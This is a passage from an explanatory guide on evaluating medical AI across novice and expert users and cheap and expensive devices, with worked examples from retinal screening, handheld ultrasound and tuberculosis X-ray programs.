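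The MAE was 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 in Nairobi. The Nairobi figure is more informative because the team had first adapted the network on data from 120 other participants in Chicago but had no such data from Nairobi. Only two people did the scanning in Chicago and three in Nairobi, so one unusually skilled or clumsy operator could shift a whole city's result.

The two cities differed much more in how many sweeps the system rejected, 7.9% in Chicago and 1.8% in Nairobi. The Chicago operators had learned from a handout, spoken instructions and a brief demonstration. After Chicago, the investigators changed the training and gave the Nairobi operators six hours of hands-on practice. Better training is the obvious explanation for the lower rejection rate, although the operators and patients also differed. A quality check can keep the average error low by rejecting the worst recordings, but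 poor technique then leads to repeated scans or missing estimates. Comparing only the MAEs would have shown almost no difference between the cities.

Two studies have now tested novices with handhelds on several hundred women each, compared with 56 in the study by Gomes and colleagues. Neither shows that the 2022 system would have passed in its original form, because one tested a different network with built-in help for the operator and the other tested an adapted version of the original. Both are still stronger evidence about the intended setting than any pooled figure from 2022.

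The evidence also comes from few places. Only one of 17 studies in an earlier meta-analysis came from a low- or middle-income country, according to the review of AI fetal ultrasound. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for evaluating a pilot of AI dating in Zambia. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system for gestational age* is a protocol for testing a different system, on a GE handheld, in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The system's developers trained it on more than 2 million images from Australia, India and the United Kingdom, so the study will test it on women from countries not included in its training data.

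## Choosing the groups and collecting data that can tell them apart

In the 2022 dating study, only 56 women had sweeps by a novice with a handheld probe, although Google's team had designed the system for that setting. Evaluators have to plan for enough data from each group before collection starts, because later analysis can't make up for data that were never collected. Barocas and colleagues describe the choices involved, using face recognition as their example, and most of these choices apply equally to clinical tools.

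### Turning the intended use into a table

Choosing the groups starts with the maker's statement of intended use. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a retinal AI called AEYE-DS for health care providers to detect more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy (FDA, 2024). Its statement of intended use names two cameras, the tabletop Topcon NW400 and the handheld Optomed Aurora. The statement doesn't specify how experienced the photographer must be, so it covers both novices and trained photographers.

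Suppose a retinal tool has a similar statement. Its evaluator lists every combination of user, camera and patient group, then uses booking records and purchasing plans to estimate each one's likely share of real use.

| User and camera | Patients under 55 | Patients 55 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, handheld | 25% | 35% | **60%** |
| Novice, tabletop | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Expert, handheld | 2% | 3% | 5% |
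| Expert, tabletop | 8% | 12% | 20% |

The split at age 55 has a precedent in one of the two AEYE-DS studies with the handheld camera, where the tool did significantly better in patients under 55 than in older ones.

Novices with handhelds account for most of the expected use, so the study must include enough of their patients to assess that combination separately. Experts with handhelds will be rare in practice, but the evaluator may still want to include some, because without them nobody can tell whether a poor result for novices with handhelds comes from the camera or the operator.

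### Defining each attribute so that someone can measure it

Studies have used "novice" to mean different things. The midwives in the study by Gomes and colleagues had eight hours of training, the novices in the study by Stringer and colleagues had one day, and the AEYE-DS operators had never photographed an eye before. A protocol should therefore state the hours of training and the number of previous scans that make someone a novice.

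Operators also gain experience during the study. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* tracks the image quality of three handheld cameras from the first fifth of patients to the last, to look for a learning curve. Someone who has photographed 200 patients is hardly a novice, so the protocol should specify when, if ever, an operator leaves the novice group.

To decide whether a device is low-cost, the evaluator needs its exact model and its price in a given year, including any tablet or subscription it requires. Prices change, so it's safer to record the device model and work out the price group later. Whether a device is handheld is a separate attribute, even if handheld devices are often cheap.

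Patient attributes are harder to choose and record. Barocas and colleagues distinguish social constructs, such as race and gender, from observable properties, such as skin tone. Social constructs matter because disadvantage is often tied to them, but the evaluator should ask people how they identify, since guessing from appearance is inaccurate and imposes a label on them. Observable properties avoid some of this difficulty, but a performance gap between skin tones doesn't establish one between races. Some people may not want their group recorded, because the data could be misused.

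Even a routine field can be ambiguous. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA gives the example of a hospital and a manufacturer that both hold data labelled "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report. The evaluator should write down the source of each attribute along with its value.

### A few groups or many

Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses fixed in advance and aim for conclusive evidence, from exploratory ones, which look for possible gaps. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for every other factor that could affect performance, which is feasible only for a small number of groups. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory.

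A short list of groups is better because each further split leaves fewer patients in each group. The table above has eight cells, and splitting them by sex and by five clinics would produce 80. Among 1,000 patients with a base rate of 10%, each cell would contain about one diseased patient. Some cells would look bad by chance, and a maker who could choose groups after seeing the results could publish only the favourable results.

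A short list contains only the groups that someone thought to include, so it can miss a combination of characteristics for which the model performs poorly. Barocas and colleagues cite *Gender Shades*, in which three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall.

The best compromise is to fix a few primary groups in the protocol, record enough data to examine many others, and label everything outside the primary list exploratory. For the invented tool, the primary questions might be whether sensitivity reaches 80% when novices use handhelds, and how much sensitivity novices lose by using a handheld. An unexpected gap elsewhere becomes a hypothesis to test on new patients.

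In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies for a subgroup plan that generally covers sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site, equipment such as camera brand, and the user's skill where relevant. A company needs enough patients in a subgroup for a proper statistical test only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" are enough. This is a weak requirement for a tool aimed at novices with handheld devices, and an evaluator would do better to treat the intended use itself as a claim about those users and devices. The draft isn't final, but the agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

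### Crossed, nested and paired designs

In a crossed design, every kind of user uses every device. If an attribute instead occurs at only one site, the design is nested, and analysts cannot separate the attribute's effect from the site's.

Suppose the invented tool has these true sensitivities among patients at a city hospital:

| | Tabletop camera | Handheld camera |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 94% | 90% |
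| Novice | 90% | 80% |

At a rural clinic, where more patients have cataracts, every figure is 5 points lower. The investigators don't know any of this and can learn only what their study design allows.

| Design | Sensitivities they observe | What they can estimate | What they cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts use tabletops at the hospital; novices use handhelds at the clinic | 94% and 75% | How each arrangement performs in its own setting | How much of the 19-point gap comes from the user, the camera or the patients |
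| Experts use both cameras at the hospital; novices use both at the clinic | 94% and 90%; 85% and 75% | The loss from using a handheld at each site: 4 and 10 points | Whether the novices or the clinic's patients explain the lower figures |
| Both kinds of user use both cameras at both sites | All eight figures | The effects of user, camera, their combination and site | Whether other sites and camera models would give the same results |
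| Novices at the clinic photograph every patient with both cameras | 85% and 75% | The loss from using a handheld for novices there, with fewer patients | Anything about experts |

In the first design, the 19 points consist of 4 for the handheld, 4 for the novice, another 6 because novices have particular trouble with handhelds, and 5 for the clinic's patients. The investigators see only the total, which many other combinations could also produce. The design still shows that the 75% result is below the required 80%, but it doesn't show whether the clinic should buy better cameras or train its staff.

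The study by Gomes and colleagues resembled the second design because all its novices were in Zambia. Barocas and colleagues give a face-recognition example of the same problem, in which everyone with glasses is in poor light and nobody else is. If the system fails on those pictures, nobody can tell from the data whether the glasses or the lighting caused it.

Nesting can even make a bad model look good. For example, the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues could score better by recognising the hospital. The FDA warns in its draft that such a shortcut is particularly hard to notice when the test data have the same pattern as the training data.

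Investigators sometimes simplify a study by holding a factor constant, for instance by excluding patients with cataract. In the example, this might remove the difference between the sites, but it would also hide whether handhelds perform especially poorly in these patients. Barocas and colleagues prefer to include a range of values for each factor and report performance for the combinations.

#### Scanning the same patient twice

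In paired acquisition, operators scan each patient with both devices, or two operators scan the same patient, so differences between patients can't cause a performance gap. One comparison of two ultrasound devices used this design, scanning the same 155 women with both.

Suppose novices at the clinic photograph 100 diseased patients with both cameras. The tool detects the disease from both photographs in 70 patients, from only the tabletop photograph in 15, from only the handheld photograph in 5 and from neither in 10. Its sensitivity is 85% with the tabletop camera and 75% with the handheld. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 1 to 19 points. With the same sensitivities in two separate groups of 100 diseased patients, it would run from about −1 to 21 points, so pairing gives a more precise estimate with half the patients.

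Even with paired photographs, the order of the cameras can affect the results, because the first flash can narrow the pupil and patients get tired. Investigators should randomise which camera comes first and pause between photographs, as the AEYE-DS investigators did in a small consistency study, where operators waited at least eight minutes.

That study was both crossed and paired. Three novices each photographed 21 patients with two Aurora cameras, twice per camera, although one patient left before the last two sets. The tool gave the same result for all three operators in 39 of 41 comparisons, and for both cameras in 60 of 62. Because the two cameras were the same model and every operator was a novice, these figures don't measure how the tool performs with tabletop cameras or expert operators. They also don't measure accuracy, since the tool could give the same wrong result for all three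 operators.

In *Handheld Fundus Camera for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Midena, Zennaro and colleagues (2022) photographed the same eyes with handheld and tabletop cameras, but used only one operator, who had no previous experience. Of 423 eyes, about 15 (3.55%) needed referral according to the handheld photographs and about 14 (3.31%) according to the tabletop ones. These similar totals could include different eyes, and the effect of experience can't be estimated from one operator.

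A paired study can also change two things at once, such as the camera and the graders. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Hand-Held Fundus Camera and Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy*, two retina specialists graded the photographs from the standard camera, while an AI and a different ophthalmologist graded those from the handheld. The handheld setup had a sensitivity of 83.2% against the standard camera, but the shortfall could come from the camera or the graders. Running the same AI on both sets of photographs would have separated the camera's effect from the graders'.

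### Representative samples, quotas and reweighting

Barocas and colleagues describe four sources of test data: existing datasets, material scraped from the web, records from where people use the system, and new data collected for the purpose. Existing datasets are the cheapest, but they often lack group labels and contain few members of rare groups. Collecting new data costs the most, but it lets the evaluator control both the labels and the number of people from each group.

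A representative sample reproduces the mix of real use. With quotas, the evaluator recruits a set number from each group. If the invented study recruits 1,000 patients and 10% in every cell have the disease, the two approaches yield these numbers of diseased patients:

| Cell | Representative sample | Equal quotas | Weight after equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, handheld | 60 | 25 | 2.4 |
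| Expert, tabletop | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Novice, tabletop | 15 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Expert, handheld | 5 | 25 | 0.2 |

Each patient's weight is their cell's share of real use divided by its share of the sample. With the hospital sensitivities given earlier, the unweighted pooled sensitivity under equal quotas is 88.5%. Weighting lowers it to 84.8%, the sensitivity for the intended mix.

Reweighting makes the pooled estimate less precise because a few patients carry most of the weight. By a standard approximation, the 100 diseased patients in the quota sample give only as much precision as about 59 equally weighted patients. Equal quotas also cut the most important cell, novices with handhelds, from 60 diseased patients to 25. It makes more sense to set a minimum for each primary group, keep at least 60 diseased patients in the novice-handheld cell, and recruit extra patients for the small cells only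 where a planned comparison requires them.

The AEYE-DS studies did not recruit extra diseased patients. In the first, about 12% of the 317 participants had the disease, or roughly 38 people. Sensitivity was 92%, with an interval from 79% to 97%. The investigators found no significant effect of age, sex or race/ethnicity, but with roughly 38 diseased patients split into groups, they could have detected only very large gaps in sensitivity.

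Weighting corrects the proportions of patients between cells, but not biased selection within a cell. If a rural clinic recruits mainly people who already have blurred vision, giving its patients more weight increases the effect of that bias. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that selection can invalidate comparisons between groups unless the evaluator knows or assumes how patients were selected.

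They also show that even an ideal model, tested on perfectly representative data, will usually perform differently across groups whose patients differ. Suppose a tool detects 95% of severe cases and 75% of moderate ones, whichever camera is used. If 80% of the diseased patients in the handheld group have moderate disease and the rest have severe disease, the tool's sensitivity in that group is 79%. If 40% of those in the tabletop group have moderate disease, its sensitivity there is 87%.

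To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole test population to match one group's mix of a characteristic such as severity, then compare the result with that group's actual performance. Here the reweighted figure is also 79%, so severity accounts for the gap. The check can't show whether moderate cases are inherently hard or the model is bad at them. It also works only if someone recorded severity.

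### What to log

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Device make, model, serial number and settings | One faulty unit can look like a weak model |
| AI software version and threshold for each patient | An update halfway through can look like a gap between early and late sites |
| User's code, training hours and number of scans so far | A novice gap may come from one person or disappear with practice |
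| Every attempt, with its time and order | The final image hides the work it took to get it |
| Every rejected image, the reason, and whether a person or the software rejected it | Poor images may be concentrated in one group |
| Any help given, such as eye drops to widen the pupil | Some clinics cannot offer it |
| Every patient enrolled, including those who left or got no result | Dropping them can flatter the tool |
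| Patient attributes and the source of each | Sites may define the same attribute differently |

Failed attempts are easy to leave out of the data, and they were common in the second AEYE-DS study. The tool eventually gave a result for 99% of participants, but novices could submit images up to six times, and only 75% of participants got a result on the first submission. A busy clinic that allowed only one attempt might send a quarter of its patients away without a result. If two groups both reached 99% but one needed far more attempts, only a log of the attempts would show the difference.

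The FDA's draft suggests recording the software version automatically for each patient and asks for a full account of everyone enrolled. Recording attempts and rejections automatically is also a good idea, since operators under pressure are unlikely to write down every failed photograph.

### Checking the reference standard in every group

The last step before testing is to check that the reference standard is equally accurate for every group. Barocas and colleagues warn that if the labels are wrong in ways nobody can identify, the results are meaningless, however careful the rest of the design is.

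Ideally, the reference grade shouldn't depend on any of the users or devices being compared. But in *Clinical validation of a smartphone-based retinal camera for diabetic retinopathy screening*, investigators photographed 327 people with both a handheld and a tabletop camera, then used the grade from the tabletop photographs as the reference. If only the handheld photograph showed a real lesion, the comparison would count it as a handheld error, so the handheld camera could never score higher than the tabletop one.

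The AEYE-DS investigators avoided this problem. After the novice had finished, a professional photographer took wide-angle photographs of every participant's retinas through widened pupils, and an independent reading centre graded them. The photographer also took optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section and can reveal swelling that a photograph misses. In the second study, the tool's sensitivity was 93% when judged against the photographs alone and 90% when judged against the photographs and OCT scans together. If the hospital had an OCT machine and the rural clinic didn't, the tool's measured sensitivity could differ by this much between them even if it performed identically at both.

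An evaluator can look for such differences by comparing how many patients in each group have no reference result, how often graders disagree, and how long after the AI examination patients had the reference examination. In its draft, the FDA also asks how many clinicians graded each case, what qualifications they had and whether they could see the AI's output. If, for example, graders disagree on 4% of hospital patients and 15% of clinic patients, specialists should regrade a sample from both sites without knowing which site each picture came from. Otherwise the evaluator may blame novices or low-cost cameras for errors in the reference standard.

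## Comparing performance across cheap and expensive devices

A model works only from the image or recording that a device produces, so two devices used on the same patient can give it different inputs. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, attributes the differences between retinal cameras to optics, sensors, how operators take the picture and the maker's image processing. X-ray machines differ in similar ways.

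| What differs | Effect on the image | Possible effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A small lesion covers fewer pixels | If software shrinks a photograph to a quarter of its width, a spot 8 pixels wide becomes 2 pixels wide, and one that started at 2 almost disappears |
| Noise | Random speckle covers the picture, especially in poor light | The model may miss a faint lesion or mistake speckle for one |
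| Field of view | The picture includes more or less of the organ | Disease outside the frame never reaches the model |
| Detector | The same tissue comes out lighter or darker | Scores may rise or fall for everyone |
| Maker's processing | Software sharpens, smooths or adds contrast before saving | Faint marks that the model relies on may become stronger or vanish |

These changes can shift the scores without changing the AUC, as in the earlier example of handheld photographs that all scored a little low. Suppose a person's chest X-ray always scores half as high on device B as on device A. With a shared threshold of 22, the tool flags a patient with tuberculosis who scores 40 on A but clears the same patient at 20 on B.

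Halving the threshold for device B would solve this problem completely. But if a device's images are so noisy that they change how the model ranks patients, the AUC falls and no threshold can restore the lost accuracy.

### Five X-ray systems and one tuberculosis program

Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, tested a program that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis. They ran two versions of it on images from 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had tuberculosis according to laboratory tests. The images came from five X-ray systems. These are the results for version 7, the newer of the two:

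| System | Where | People | With tuberculosis | AUC (95% interval) | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Threshold for 70% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft Light, portable | Clinics, Lesotho | 678 | 69 | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 28 | 35 |
| Fujifilm FDR Smart | Clinics, South Africa | 542 | 65 | 0.91 (0.87–0.95) | 29 | 21 |
| Innomed 1 | Survey, Lesotho | 1,890 | 48 | 0.83 (0.77–0.89) | 7 | 21 |
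| Innomed 2 | Survey, Lesotho | 2,525 | 89 | 0.87 (0.83–0.91) | 26 | 27 |
| Sedecal Dragon | Survey, Lesotho | 889 | 17 | 0.83 (0.71–0.95) | 39 | 33 |
| All | | 6,524 | 288 | 0.87 (0.84–0.89) | 22 | 27 |

The two Innomed systems have different models of Samsung detector. The AUCs are fairly similar, but the threshold that gives 90% sensitivity ranges from 7 to 39.

The last two columns also show which systems could meet the World Health Organization's minimum for a triage test, 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, so a system can meet both targets only if its threshold for 90% sensitivity is at least as high as its threshold for 70% specificity. Fujifilm and Sedecal meet this condition, but the other three systems don't, with Innomed 2 missing it by one point.

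If all five sites used the overall threshold of 22, the program would miss the five or so Innomed 1 patients with tuberculosis who scored below 7, plus those who scored between 7 and 22. The study's main tables don't give the sensitivity on each system at 22, but they give enough to work out a range. With 90% sensitivity overall, the program misses about 29 of the 288 patients with tuberculosis. On the other four systems, sensitivity falls to 90% only at thresholds above 22, so at 22 the program misses at most 24 of their 240 patients. The rest of the missed patients must be on Innomed 1, which means at least 5 and could mean as many as 29 of its 48 patients. If the program missed 5% of patients on the other systems, or 12 people, it would miss 17 on Innomed 1, and its sensitivity there would be about 65%.

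Staff at that site might not notice anything wrong, because specificity on Innomed 1 would be at least 70% and they would see relatively few false alarms. On the Sedecal system, the same threshold would find at least 90% of the patients with tuberculosis, but specificity would be below 70%, so more healthy people would need a laboratory test.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of changing the threshold with a screening project in the Philippines that used another program, qXR. Raising qXR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, but also the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These estimates are rough because most people whom the program cleared never had a laboratory test.

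### How much of the difference comes from the hardware

There is only weak evidence that any of the five systems ranks patients worse than another. The only significant difference in AUC was between Fujifilm and Innomed 1 (P = 0.04), and with ten possible pairs, one low P value is not surprising. The difference was no longer significant after Nzimande and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons.

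The thresholds are also uncertain. Only 17 people on the Sedecal system had tuberculosis, so a single patient's score largely determines its threshold of 39. The Innomed 1 threshold of 7 depends on the five or so lowest-scoring patients.

The X-ray system also differed by country. All 542 people in the South African group were X-rayed on the Fujifilm system, and nobody in Lesotho was. The study reports a higher AUC in South Africa than in Lesotho (0.91 against 0.86), but this difference can't be separated from the difference between devices. Nzimande and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and advise caution.

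The patients also came from two different studies. The Delft and Fujifilm images show people who went to a clinic with symptoms. The images from the other three systems come from a household survey, in which people generally had a laboratory test only if they had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two Innomed systems, which were both used in that survey in the same country. Their thresholds of 7 and 26 are far apart, but the two systems may have been used on different kinds of people.

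Differences between patients could alone explain the spread. Tuberculosis scars the lungs, and scars can look like active disease, so people who have had it before tend to score higher even when they are well. The AUC was 0.76 in people with previous tuberculosis and 0.89 in everyone else (P < 0.01). To reach 70% specificity, the threshold had to be 61 for people with previous tuberculosis and 21 for the rest. The AUC also fell with age, from 0.92 in people under 35 to 0.88 in those aged 35 to 59 and 0.79 in those 60 and over.

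HIV status barely affected the AUC, which was 0.87 in people with HIV and 0.86 in those without, but the thresholds for 90% sensitivity were 29 with HIV and 9 without. Men and women had the same AUC, 0.86, but needed thresholds of 29 and 7 respectively. A system that happened to examine mostly women without HIV might therefore need a low threshold regardless of its detector.

On the same images, the older version of the program, version 6, needed thresholds between 51 and 54 on all five systems. Its scores were also closer together, with the middle half of people scoring between 45 and 61, compared with 3 and 34 in version 7. That explains some of the difference, but the range of thresholds grew from 3 points to 32, while the middle half of the scores became only about twice as wide. The hardware and patients were the same for both versions, so version 7 must respond more strongly to something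 that differs between the groups, with chance adding to the effect in the smallest ones.

The study includes no prices, so it can't be used to determine whether cheap hardware does worse. Only the Delft Light is described as portable, and its AUC was the third highest of the five. It did worse than the Fujifilm system, the only other one used in clinics, but the two were used in different countries and the difference was not significant.

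The results are a good reason to check a threshold before using it at a new site, but they don't show which X-ray machine to buy.

### Setting a threshold for each device

A programme can choose its own threshold by testing the tool on the device it will use and the patients it will serve. The programme needs laboratory results for everyone in the test, or for a random sample of the people the tool clears. It then picks the threshold that gives the required sensitivity and checks that threshold on new patients.

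The software version has to stay the same throughout the comparison. Chen and colleagues describe an update to Lunit, another chest X-ray program, that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity dropped from 45.8% to 23.1%. A new threshold restored 90% sensitivity, but specificity was not significantly better than in the old version.

A device-specific threshold can be a mistake if patients caused the difference. Suppose the Innomed 1 figure of 7 reflects the people in the survey rather than the detector. If the machine later moves to a clinic where many people have had tuberculosis before, a threshold of 7 would flag most of the healthy ones. A paired test, which examines the same people on both devices, avoids this mistake. In the invented example, testing a few dozen people would show that B halves every score, and the investigators wouldn't need to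 know who was ill. They would still need laboratory results to find out whether either device ranks patients well.

### Retinal cameras

In Tang's comparison, a refurbished Canon CR-2 costs about R$95,000 in Brazil and a refurbished Nikon NF5050 about R$35,000. Both are desktop cameras. In a Brazilian dataset of 8,524 patients, specialists judged 18.6% of the Nikon photographs inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones.

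Nearly all of the difference came from photographs that failed on image field, the part of the retina in the frame (15.8% against 4.8%). The Nikon did slightly better on focus. Framing depends on the operator and the clinic's routine as well as the camera, so better optics may not explain the difference.

Tang then trained models on Canon photographs only and tested them on both cameras.

| Task | AUC on Canon (95% interval) | AUC on Nikon (95% interval) |
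|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 (0.916–0.963) | 0.946 (0.932–0.957) |
| Macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) | 0.952 (0.928–0.975) | 0.952 (0.931–0.965) |
| Hypertensive retinopathy (damage from high blood pressure) | 0.864 (0.809–0.909) | 0.690 (0.635–0.745) |
| Haemorrhage (bleeding in the retina) | 0.804 (0.670–0.891) | 0.569 (0.451–0.716) |

The cheaper camera appeared to do as well as the more expensive one on diabetic retinopathy but worse on hypertensive retinopathy and haemorrhage, so a programme that checked only diabetic retinopathy would miss the difference. The evidence is firmest for hypertensive retinopathy, where the two cameras' intervals don't overlap. The fall for haemorrhage is larger but less certain. The cameras photographed different patients, which may explain part of either fall.

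Tang concludes that the choice of classifier, the component that turns image features into a diagnosis, matters less than the camera. The results for grading the stage of retinopathy don't fit that conclusion well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with specialists and 0 is chance, the classifier that did best on images from the expensive Canon camera scored 0.692 on those images but 0.527 on images from the cheap Nikon. Another classifier scored 0.662 on Canon images and 0.716 on Nikon images. A developer who chose between the two using only Canon images would have picked the one that did worse on the Nikon.

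Testing every camera on the same patients gives better evidence, as this design did for the handheld ultrasound probe. *Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence*, the source of the EyeCheckup sensitivities quoted earlier, comes close to this design. Its patients came from one Turkish clinic, but the number with results differs by camera, so the comparison is only partly paired.

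| | Aurora (handheld) | Canon CR-2 (tabletop) | Topcon NW400 (tabletop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 875 | 704 | 585 |
| Patients whose photographs the AI could analyse | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients who needed eye drops to widen the pupil | 62% | 31% | 78% |
| Sensitivity, more-than-mild retinopathy | 90.5% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Specificity, more-than-mild retinopathy | 97.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% |
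| Sensitivity, sight-threatening retinopathy | 95.1% (78 of 82) | 96.0% (72 of 75) | 98.5% (67 of 68) |

*Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence* gives no AUC by camera. Sensitivity was lower and specificity slightly higher on the handheld Aurora, as would happen if its photographs generally received lower scores. If so, a lower threshold for the Aurora might detect some of the missed patients. The investigators excluded people with cataract, so the Aurora might do worse in an ordinary clinic.

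With a different AI, the same handheld did about as well as a tabletop camera. In *Results for AI algorithm for autonomous screening detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Hutton gives the company's figures for AEYE-DS on the tabletop Topcon NW400 as 93.0% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity. In the two handheld studies described earlier, novices achieved sensitivities of 92% and 93%, and according to the FDA, specificity was 94% and 89%. The confidence intervals for the handheld sensitivities are wide enough that the handheld's true sensitivity could be several percentage points higher or lower than the tabletop camera's.

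Midena and colleagues also found no disadvantage for the handheld Aurora when people graded the photographs. Of the 423 eyes they photographed with both cameras, 2 were ungradable on the handheld and 4 on the tabletop. Graders found retinopathy in 110 eyes with the handheld and 96 with the tabletop. There was no independent reference standard to show whether the extra 14 eyes really had retinopathy.

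In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Hand-Held Fundus Camera and Artificial Intelligence*, the handheld setup's sensitivity was 83.2% with the standard camera as the reference and 89.1% with a clinical examination as the reference.

An AI's performance can also differ between tabletop cameras. In *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, Aduriz-Lorenzo, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) tested an AI called DRISTi on about 190 images from each of four camera types. Sensitivity was between 93% and 100%, which fits their description of its performance as consistent across cameras, but specificity was 86.2% on the Topcon and 98.7% on the Zeiss, with intervals that don't overlap. At those rates, a clinic would get about 14 false alarms per 100 healthy eyes with the Topcon and 1 with the Zeiss.

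Differences between the patient groups may explain this gap. More than half of the false alarms were eyes with mild retinopathy, which the tool is not supposed to flag. If the Topcon set contained more of these eyes, the tool's specificity on that set would be lower. The study also excluded poor-quality images, and its authors include staff of Artelus, the tool's maker.

### Counting photographs that the AI can't read

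Leaving out unreadable photographs can hide the main weakness of a cheap camera. Suppose 100 people with a disease attend a screening clinic. The AI can't read the photographs of 20 of them, and it detects the disease in 72 of the other 80. Its sensitivity is 90% if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable photographs, but 72% if the evaluator counts them as missed cases.

| Rule for unreadable photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred |
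|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 72 of 80 (90%) | 648 of 720 (90%) | 144 |
| Count them as negative | 72 of 100 (72%) | 828 of 900 (92%) | 144 |
| Refer them all to a specialist | 92 of 100 (92%) | 648 of 900 (72%) | 344 |

An expensive camera that leaves only 2% of photographs unreadable, but is otherwise identical to this one, would look the same if the evaluator excluded unreadable photographs. Counting them as negative gives a sensitivity of 72% for the cheap camera and 88% for the expensive one. If the clinic refers everyone with an unreadable photograph, the cheap camera appears slightly more sensitive, at 92% against 90%, because it sends so many people to a specialist without a diagnosis. It leads to 344 referrals, compared with 196 for the expensive camera.

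No single rule is right for every purpose, so an evaluator should report how many diseased people in each device group the tool detected, how many it missed and how many got no result. The evaluator should also report how many healthy people in each group the tool wrongly flagged, how many it correctly cleared and how many got no result, because these counts show how many unnecessary referrals each device causes.

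Luo and Wang (2026), in *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, reviewed 14 studies of AI for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina, and found that most excluded unreadable photographs. Only two of the studies used smartphone cameras. Their sensitivity was similar to that of the studies using desktop cameras and their specificity was lower, but two studies are too few for a firm comparison.

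Excluding ungradable photographs can change the results considerably. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a test of four commercial products on the same photographs of 689 people in Tanzania. Sensitivity ranged from 83.9% to 93.7% on all the photographs, and from 91.2% to 96.6% without those that human graders considered ungradable. The product with the lowest initial sensitivity therefore gained at least 7 points.

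In the Turkish study, the AI found 114 of the 126 diseased patients whose Aurora photographs it could analyse, but it could not analyse the photographs of another 30 patients. Counting any diseased patients among those 30 as missed would lower the sensitivity. It would fall to 73% (114 of 156) if all 30 had the disease, and to about 87%, three points below the published figure, if they had it as often as the other patients did.

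An AI trained on one type of camera may also reject many photographs from another. Review of Optometry's *Study shows potential of AI-powered diabetic eye screenings* describes an AI trained on photographs from tabletop cameras and then used with a handheld camera. It classed 15.4% of the images as ungradable, twice the rate of human graders. Its sensitivity for disease needing referral was 86%. If that figure excludes the ungradable images, and such images were as common among people with the disease as among everyone else, the AI detected only about 73% of the people with the disease.

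Alves, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera*, used the opposite rule in Brazil and counted photographs as negative when the AI couldn't read them. Their smartphone camera and AI found all 31 cases (100% sensitivity), with a specificity of 66.3%. The rule affected only three patients, and leaving them out lowered specificity to 63%.

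The accuracy figures exclude eight people whose photographs the specialist couldn't grade, six of whom had a negative AI result. The specialist could also see the AI's colour-coded result while grading, which may have made the two agree more often.

Many programmes refer people whose photographs are unreadable, which makes medical sense because cataract is a common cause. In India, the trial reported in *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (Chauhan, Vale and colleagues, 2025) sent such patients to the district hospital for an appointment within a month. In Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* allowed up to two more attempts at a usable picture. It referred people whose photographs remained unreadable, but excluded some of them from its accuracy figures. Those figures therefore measure the AI's accuracy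 on readable photographs and largely leave out the work the camera created for specialists.

A referral rule works only if the software detects unreadable photographs. The AI at the clinic in Moga, India, rarely did, so the rule would have applied to very few people who needed it. Patients also have to reach a specialist. According to *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the Moga clinic referred 64 people, and the investigators could confirm that only 9 had followed the advice. Five of those 9 went to a facility without eye care. If people in the invented clinic followed referrals at the same rate, about 3 of the 20 diseased people with unreadable photographs would follow theirs.

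## Comparing performance across novice and expert users

Two people can get different results from the same device and the same AI because the user always does part of the work. An ultrasound operator has to hold the probe in the right place so that the software has something to analyse. A doctor who sees an AI's suggestion next to an image has to decide whether to believe it. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about a bad headache has to describe the symptoms, understand the reply and choose what to do. A person can be an expert in one role and a novice in another, such as an experienced nurse using an ultrasound probe for the first time.

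| Role | Useful comparison | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who acquires the image | Novices and experts scanning the same patients, each with and without AI guidance | Usable images as a share of all views attempted, time taken, and the accuracy of diagnoses made from the images |
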